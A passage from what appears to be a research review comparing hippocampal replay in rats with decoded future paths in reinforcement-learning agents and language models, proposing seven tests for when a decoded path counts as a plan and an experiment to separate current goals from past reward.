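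The network can also represent competing paths at the same time. In a level with two equally short routes, both appeared in the path channels at first. Channels for different directions inhibit one another on the same square, so the slightly stronger path soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed these inhibitory connections, both paths stayed active.

This meets most of the 2024 definition of a search, and it was missing from the earlier analysis. It is still unclear what counts as evaluation. The activity resembles a score, since targets raise it and walls lower it, but it doesn't represent a path's length or future reward. The network usually chooses shorter routes only because they join up sooner. The score is also spread over individual squares, which may be why no probe for the value of a whole plan had worked.

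Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning, and that this settles whether such systems can exist. That seems fair if a local score of this kind counts as representing a goal, but the account of the mechanism doesn't depend on the label. The researchers found the same main parts in four other trained networks. They also used their account of the mechanism to improve the agent, which had trained on boards ten squares wide. When they strengthened the extension kernels by a factor of 1.4, it could solve a level 40 squares wide.

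### Where will a foraging agent be in 50 steps?

Decoding gives a less certain answer when researchers do not intervene. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied a model-free agent as neuroscientists would study an animal. The agent had to find food and water and avoid predators in an arena 96 squares wide, and it could see only a small area around itself. It explored a new arena in widening loops and later returned directly to places where it had found food.

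A linear decoder could use the agent's activations to estimate, better than chance, where the agent would be 50 to 100 steps later or had been 50 to 100 steps earlier. This worked only when the agent had also been trained to report its current position.

An agent that tracks its position and has regular habits will be partly predictable whether or not it has chosen a route. The researchers reasonably describe the agent's behaviour as planning-like. However, they did not change the decoded future to see whether the agent went somewhere else, so the decoding is weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban experiments.

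### An agent with a built-in ability to imagine

In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar gave their agent the ability to simulate a path, so researchers know that the simulation happens without having to decode it. The agent had to learn when to use this ability.

The agent is a network of 100 units that represents the prefrontal cortex. It moves around a 4 × 4 maze with a hidden reward. After it finds the reward, it repeatedly returns to it from random starting places until 20 seconds are up. At each point, it can take a real step, which takes 400 ms, or simulate a path of up to eight steps, which takes 120 ms. To simulate a path, the network picks a step based on its current tendencies, predicts where that step would lead, and continues from there. It then receives the simulated path as input, along with a prediction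 of whether the path reached the goal.

The network's weights stay fixed during an imagined path, but the path changes the network's activity and, through it, the next action. In many theories of replay, by contrast, replay is assumed to work by changing the connections between cells, which may be too slow to affect a choice a moment later.

After training, the agent used about 30% of its turns to imagine a path, most often when it was far from the goal and at the start of a journey. The 94 people who played the same game also paused longest in those situations. The correlation between a person's thinking time and the agent's probability of imagining a path was 0.19. It fell to 0.07 after controlling for distance to the goal, which by itself had a correlation of 0.27 with thinking time. The agent therefore reproduces only a little about human pauses beyond the effect of distance.

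Some of the reported similarity between the agent's imagined paths and replay in Widloski and Foster's rats comes from the design. The researchers made the imagined paths run forward from the agent's position and took the 120 ms from research on the speed of mental simulation. They also drew the imagined steps from the tendencies of an agent that had already learned where the reward was, so we would expect many of the paths to reach it. The model shows that replay could guide an immediate choice in this way and be worth the time it takes, but it doesn't show that rats use replay like this.

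### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its basic training teaches it to predict the next token, so it might write fluently without planning ahead. Rhyme is a convenient test for planning because a good rhyming line has to end on a suitable word and make sense leading up to it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet. They separated its activations into "features", patterns that each tend to respond to one idea. In one example, the first line was about a man grabbing a carrot, and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the feature for one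 rhyme and strengthened another, the model ended the line differently and changed the words leading up to the ending to suit it. The same intervention at other points in the text had no effect. According to Anthropic, the researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought.

Hanna and Ameisen turned this result into a general test. In their test, a representation of a future word counts as a plan only if it causes the model both to write that word later (forward planning) and to write a context that suits the word (backward planning). Suppose a model is completing a sentence about the capital of Texas and already represents "Austin" before it writes "is". The representation may well cause the model to write "Austin", but the model would have written "is" whatever the capital was called, so there is no backward planning.

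One study tested five Qwen-3 models, with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights, on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct continuation is "an accountant", and to choose "an" over "a", the model must already represent "accountant" in some form. All five models usually wrote "a" when that was correct. The two smallest always wrote "a", the middle two sometimes wrote "an" when it was needed, and only the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

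The models that succeeded had features for the upcoming noun. When the researchers switched these features off, the models became less likely to write "an". When they multiplied the features by five in cases where a model had failed, "an" became much more likely, while boosting random features did not help. The effect became much weaker when the researchers repeated the intervention while holding all the other features fixed. The noun features therefore seem to act partly through other features that select the article, rather than only by favouring "an" directly.

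This is planning one word ahead. The researchers found the same thing with "is" and "are", where it is less plausible that the model treats the two words as one long word, as it might with "an accountant". Couplets require a model to plan further ahead, and the Qwen models did much less of this. The largest rhymed about 60% of the time. It usually began the second line with little preparation, and its activity drew on the first line's final sound only near the end of the second.

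Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the features for that sound with those for a different one. The larger models often switched to the new rhyme, which is forward planning. If they had also planned backward, the new second line should have led up to the new rhyme better than the original line did. The researchers tested this by removing the last word from both lines and having the models, still steered towards the new rhyme, finish them. The models produced the new rhyme about equally often after either line, so they showed little sign of backward planning. In a few couplets, the larger models did have features for a specific upcoming word, and strengthening these in ordinary prose sometimes produced a whole phrase that fitted the word, such as "in the night".

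Forward and backward planning both increased with model size, but forward planning increased at smaller sizes. The largest Qwen model in the study is small by current standards, so the scarcity of long-range planning in it is weak evidence about today's leading models.

Other work on rhyme suggests that planning depends on more than model size. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui tested models from three families at more than ten sizes. A probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break, and more easily in larger models from every family. But when they replaced the activations there with those from another text, they found that only Gemma-3-27B depended on them. However, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning circuits similar to those in Claude 3.5 Haiku in other language models. The results may differ because of the models or the methods, but in either case a probe's ability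 to read the rhyme is a poor guide to whether the model uses it.

### The next event in a story

Stories are longer than couplets, and much of what happens later in them can be predicted from what has already happened. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) divided 2,000 stories by four models with 24 to 32 billion weights into 23,355 events. They labelled each event by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the physical world. Probes predicted the type of an event at least four events ahead more accurately than guessing from the overall frequencies of the types.

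The researchers also made predictions from the text alone, using a separate model to convert the story so far into a list of numbers. Probes on the activations clearly beat these predictions for the next event, but not for later ones. If two characters are quarrelling, a reader can guess that their relationship will soon change, and a probe may be detecting the same clues.

In one model, OLMo, pushing the activations towards "relationship" events throughout a story raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points at a moderate strength, and pushing away from them lowered it by 24. The same method did not give this control in Gemma, whose future events were the easiest to decode, and at high strengths the text broke down. Because the push was constant, even the OLMo result shows only that the activations can change what kind of story the model writes, not that the model had planned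 a particular event.

### Routes before and after reasoning

Many current language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined how this reasoning affects a decoded route. They asked the model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal in a maze one move at a time. They gave it a text map of the whole maze, so it didn't have to remember anything.

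Before the model reasoned, a probe could reconstruct a rough map of the maze from the model's activations, with about 75% of squares correct. The map usually put the agent and the goal near their true positions but showed the walls only vaguely. After the model reasoned, accuracy fell to 60%. The probe was a small neural network, because a linear probe did much worse.

The rough decoded map might explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of its wrong moves would have been right if that map had been correct. But in an open area two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so some of this agreement would arise by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the true maze better than the decoded one (87% against 82.5%), so the decoded map shows at best part of what guides the model.

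To read the route itself, Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves all at once, so that it could not guess later moves from earlier ones. It identified the next move 41.5% of the time from activations before reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activations after it. For sequences of five moves or more, the decoder did better with the activations from before reasoning, but even then it got all five moves right only 7.3% of the time. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the activations away from the wider layout and towards the next action.

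The decoder got all five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. But random guessing is an easy baseline to beat. A decoder could beat it by using only the rough direction of the goal and the agents' tendency to keep going straight, without finding a stored route. A baseline that predicted the moves from the maze alone, like the one in the Sokoban study, would show how much the activations add.

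The model's behaviour is another reason for caution when inferring its goal. In some mazes, the researchers placed a key that opened nothing. The model still picked it up on 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Keys are usually worth collecting in games, and the model may have learned this association from its training text. A decoded path to the key would therefore not show that the model had stopped pursuing the goal in its instructions.

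The researchers also tried to change the model's moves by replacing its activations with those from a maze where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This worked only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, either for the maze input or just before the answer. The first is close to giving the model a different maze, and the second is close to replacing the answer. They saw no effect when they changed a single layer at the places where the probes had found the map and the route.

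## When is a decoded future path in an AI agent a plan?

*ParaScopes* (2025) proposes the most permissive definition, that a language model plans at a given scale, such as a paragraph, if researchers can decode information about that paragraph before the model writes it. Even small models meet this standard. The decoders recovered as much information as five or more tokens of the coming text would give. The definition is easy to test and may help people monitor models, but it would also count Hanna and Ameisen's example of a model that just outputs even numbers in order as planning.

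Neuroscientists have had the same problem with replay. Most of their disputes are about whether something that looks like a plan is one, so each suggests a test.

### Seven tests

The list is a synthesis. The researchers named under each test support that test, though not necessarily the others.

1. Decoding from the activations beats decoding from the input alone. Without this comparison, researchers can credit an agent with a route that anyone could have worked out from the maze. Bush and colleagues used the raw board as their baseline, and Jung and colleagues used the text of the story so far.
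2. The path is new. A copy of an old run may be only a memory, which is why Pfeiffer and Foster kept changing where their rats set off for home. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, take a similar precaution. They don't count a word as planned if it already appears in the prompt.
3. The endpoint follows the current goal, even when another place has supplied more reward. Otherwise a place that has often paid off can pass for the goal. Gillespie and colleagues separated the two by moving the goal, and Carey and colleagues by changing what the rats wanted.
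4. The path predicts individual choices, including mistakes. If an agent's choices and its decoded paths both favour the same place, they will often agree by chance. Gillespie and colleagues compared replay with choices trial by trial for this reason, and point out that many earlier studies did not.
5. The path changes when the obstacles do. This distinguishes a route from a habit or a sense of direction. Widloski and Foster moved barriers between sessions, and Bush and colleagues made walls appear and disappear.
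6. The agent compares alternatives. A single decoded path might reflect a choice that the agent has already made in some other way. Bush and colleagues require an agent to evaluate its plans, and Taufeeque and colleagues gave their network two equally good routes to see how it chose between them.
7. Editing the path changes later behaviour coherently. This rules out activity that accompanies a choice without affecting it. Hanna and Ameisen insist on this test, as do Nainani and colleagues.

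The word "coherently" matters in the last test because almost any large enough change to a network will change its behavior. Nainani and colleagues look for a feature that represents a later word, then suppress it early. They call it planning only if this changes the next word, changes at least one word in between and removes the later word. Claude 3.5 Haiku plans the rhyme in the couplet about the carrot, but when the small model Gemma-2-2B completed it, no feature met all three conditions. Gemma's line ended in "habit", but the features for "habit" made a difference only at the last word, so the model had improvised the rhyme.

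The same model did pass the editing test on some programming tasks. In one, it had to calculate the nth tetrahedral number, which is the number of balls in a triangular pyramid n layers high. It used the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and a feature for the "2" was active before it opened the first bracket. Suppressing that feature made the model write a different program, which failed. However, the formula was probably in the model's training data, in which case the path was not new.

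Editing a network's activations can also change its output without changing a plan. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Othello-GPT, a small network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers decoded the board from its activations. When they flipped a piece on this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This is good evidence of a world model, but the researchers edited the present position, not a future move.

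An agent can have a plan without passing all seven tests. Someone who drives the usual way home may still have planned the trip, and an agent can plan with only one option in mind. The endpoint and editing tests are much harder to do without. A path to somewhere the agent isn't trying to go is at most an option it is considering, and if editing the path doesn't change what the agent does, the agent probably wasn't using it.

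### How four cases score

| Test | Awake replay | Theta sequences | Sokoban agent | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats the input alone | Partly: the rat's heading does not explain paths home, but past reward might | Partly: sweeps follow the goal more than the head, but a default scan explains their alternation | Yes: though each baseline saw at most nine squares | Mixed: clear for the next event in a story, but not for later ones |
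| Is new | Yes: replays start from new places and join separate runs | Uninformative: sweeps reach unvisited places by default | Yes: the agent forms paths in unfamiliar levels, even with extra boxes | Partly: the texts are new, but the model may recall stock phrases and formulas |
| Follows the current goal | Mostly no: replay favours old goals and unwanted rewards | Mostly yes: sweeps shifted to a new goal, though the old one had stopped paying | Untested: every target always pays | Little tested: a useless key still attracts one model |
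| Predicts choices and mistakes | Mostly no in trained rats: the link is clearer during learning | Partly: sweeps point to the goal more before correct choices, but do not predict the next movement | Mostly: probes predict box movements 50 steps ahead, with less evidence from failed levels | Partly: some models lack features for the coming noun when they choose the wrong article |
| Adjusts to obstacles | Yes: most replays go around new barriers | Doubtful: sweeps pass through walls | Yes: paths retreat from walls and grow elsewhere | Doubtful: the map decoded from one model shows walls only vaguely |
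| Involves comparison | Weak: both options sometimes appear, but rats may not compare them | Weak: sweeps also alternate where the rat has no choice | Mostly yes: rival routes suppress each other, but no score for a whole route has turned up | Limited: two possible rhymes can be active at once |
| Survives editing | Untested: no one has changed a single replayed path and watched the choice | Untested: experiments have disrupted the timing of all sweeps together | Yes: the agent follows the edited route | Varies: edits work for some rhymes and code, but not for a maze route |

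The last column combines models of very different sizes, most of them small or old by current standards, so it is weak evidence about what the best models do now.

Mistakes are a demanding test of whether a decoded path is a plan. Gillespie and colleagues' rats had more remote replay of every kind before wrong choices, which suggests that they were distracted or uncertain, not that they had replayed the wrong path. Hanna and Ameisen found a more specific pattern in medium-sized Qwen models, which had far fewer active features for the coming noun when they failed to write "an" than when they succeeded. We would expect this if a missing plan caused the mistake. The largest model had many such features whether it was right or wrong, so its mistakes need another explanation.

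A result from Nakano and colleagues is part of the evidence against theta sequences following routes around obstacles. If sweeps followed the track, place cells for the far corners of the maze should fire most when the rat reaches the fork. If sweeps ran in straight lines ahead to the left and right, they would already overshoot the corners by then, so firing should peak earlier. It did peak earlier in the one rat available, but the effect was small. On the other hand, *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* found no excess of place-cell firing around the goal that could have biased the decoded sweeps toward it.

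### Where the analogy breaks

In rats, the main alternative to planning as an explanation for replay is memory consolidation. In the network experiments, training had finished and the weights were fixed, so a decoded path cannot have been consolidating memories in the weights. Consolidation would again be a possible explanation if an agent kept learning while in use. The decoded paths may still reflect memory in a looser sense, because a recurrent network carries activity from one step to the next. In the foraging agent that Simmons-Edler and colleagues studied, a decoder could estimate where the agent had been as well as where it was going.

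For AI agents, regular behavior replaces memory consolidation as the rival explanation to planning. If an agent behaves regularly enough, a probe can predict actions the agent hasn't planned. Suppose an agent always walks clockwise around a loop of eight squares. In 50 steps, it will complete six laps and move two more squares. A probe that can decode the agent's current square can therefore predict its position 50 steps ahead perfectly, even though the agent needs only a rule for its next step.

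Comparing the probe with a baseline helps, but it doesn't prove that the decoded path is a plan. In a maze that the agent can see in full, the input may determine everything the agent will do, so a powerful enough decoder could work out the route from the maze alone. When a probe beats a simple baseline, the network has already done some of the computation needed to work out the route. But it may have computed only the next step, with the rest of the route following from habit.

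Language models raise a similar problem. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two reasons why a model's activations might predict later words. In "pre-caching", the model computes something now because it will help later, even if it doesn't help predict the next word. In "breadcrumbs", features that help predict the next word happen to help predict later ones too. The paper found much less pre-caching in small models such as GPT-2 than in larger ones.

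*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tested which features in Gemma 2 a linear decoder uses to predict up to five tokens ahead. The features that seemed most like pre-caching contributed less than the others, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. But these results are averages over ordinary text, where an occasional plan for a rhyme could easily go undetected.

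Evidence of planning also depends on the task. In models trained on an artificial grammar, *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that computation before an output mainly concerned the next few tokens. In models trained to find paths, it remained informative about much later steps. The path-finding result suggests planning, but the problem largely determines the correct path, so activations that merely stored the problem would also be informative about later steps.

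Rat decoders are trained on the rat's present position, so they can detect a path to an old goal that the rat never takes. Most network probes are instead trained on the agent's later behaviour, so they pick up whatever predicts that behaviour. They would probably miss a route to an old goal, even if the network represented it on every run. This may make networks look more like planners than rats do. It is less of a concern for the Sokoban agent, because Taufeeque and colleagues later read its paths directly from individual channels.

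The main advantage of networks is that researchers can edit one path and leave everything else alone, which has hardly been possible in a brain. Comparing trials with and without a natural replay is a poor substitute because an animal's intentions and history also affect what it replays, as *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* points out.

A failed edit is hard to interpret. When Taufeeque and colleagues changed the channels for the Sokoban agent's own movements, they redirected it 53% of the time. Edits based on a probe for the same movements succeeded only 21% of the time, because the probe also gave weight to channels merely correlated with the path. Arghal and colleagues could not change their language model's moves by editing single layers. They may have edited the wrong part of the model, or it may have had no stored route.

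### A test with two targets

Sokoban cannot show whether decoded paths depend on the current goal or on past reward, because every target gives the same reward. Researchers could test this by training a simpler agent in mazes that contain a red target and a blue target. At the start of each run, a signal would indicate which target will give a reward. It would indicate each colour equally often, but red would be worth four points and blue one. Once the agent had learned to follow the signal, it would visit both targets equally often and get 80% of its reward from red. The targets would move from maze to maze, so the agent could not simply learn to go to one place.

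The researchers then freeze the weights and run the agent in 200 new mazes where both targets are equally far away. The signal is always blue. The agent has to stand still for a few steps at the start so the researchers can decode a path before it moves.

Researchers should train the probe in mazes with only one target, red in half of the mazes and blue in the other half, so that there is no doubt which target a path leads to. A probe trained in mazes with both targets would learn whatever predicts the agent's choice and could miss a path to the target the agent didn't choose.

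Say the agent goes to blue in 180 runs and to red by mistake in 20. Three readings of the decoded path then make different predictions:

| Reading | Decoded endpoint | Agreement with where the agent goes | Effect of editing the path to end at red |
|---|---|---|---|
| The path is a plan for the current goal | Blue in about 180 runs | Close, with red endpoints before most of the 20 mistakes | The agent takes a workable route to red |
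| The network samples places by past reward | Red in about 160 runs | About 52 runs, by chance | None |
| The agent is merely predictable | Blue in about 180 runs | Close, but a decoder given only the maze and the signal may do as well | None, or a disrupted run |

The figure of 52 comes from assuming that the endpoints are blue 20% of the time wherever the agent goes. They would then match the agent's destination in 36 of the 180 runs to blue and 16 of the 20 runs to red.

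The endpoint alone would reveal sampling by past reward, but the researchers would also need the baseline and the edit to distinguish a plan from a predictable habit. They should also decode the path several times during the wait. If routes to both targets appear at first and the red one then fades, the early red endpoints are evidence of comparison rather than sampling.

The agent might also ignore the signal and go to red in most runs. If its decoded paths led to red too, and editing those paths made it go to blue, it would still be planning, but for the wrong target.

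Arghal and colleagues tried something similar with a language model, but measured only its behaviour. Each maze had two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up the key on 67% of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than in the same mazes without a key (71% against 75.5%). Researchers can't count how often keys were worth collecting in the model's training text, but they would know the exact reward history of an agent trained from scratch.

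### A plan is not a lasting goal

If the results favour planning and the decoded paths lead to blue, the agent is trying to reach blue in those runs because it was signalled to go there. It might not seek blue without the signal, or in a different kind of maze. A plan for the current run is therefore not enough to show that the agent has a lasting goal, meaning one it would pursue across many settings and by different routes.

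Experiments on maze agents show how easily researchers can mistake one goal for another. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent learned to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. A route to the cheese was also a route to the corner, so decoding the route during training could not have shown which of them the agent was seeking. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. Placing the cheese in a wider region during training made the agent more likely to seek it, but the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

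*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network trained on mazes with the cheese in the top right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network went to the top right corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others. Some of its channels tracked the cheese's location, so a network can represent a target without consistently pursuing it. Decoding the network's route in one maze would not have been enough to predict what it would do in the next.

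To show that an agent has a lasting goal, researchers would have to move the target, change its surroundings and the instructions, and make it harder to reach. The agent should still find ways to reach the same target after most of these changes.

Even a well-understood plan can give the wrong impression of what an agent prefers. The Sokoban agent favours whichever route joins up first as it plans. That is usually the shorter one, and the agent lost 0.1 points for each step in training, so it seems to be trying to save steps. Taufeeque and colleagues made it take a longer route by getting that route to join up first.
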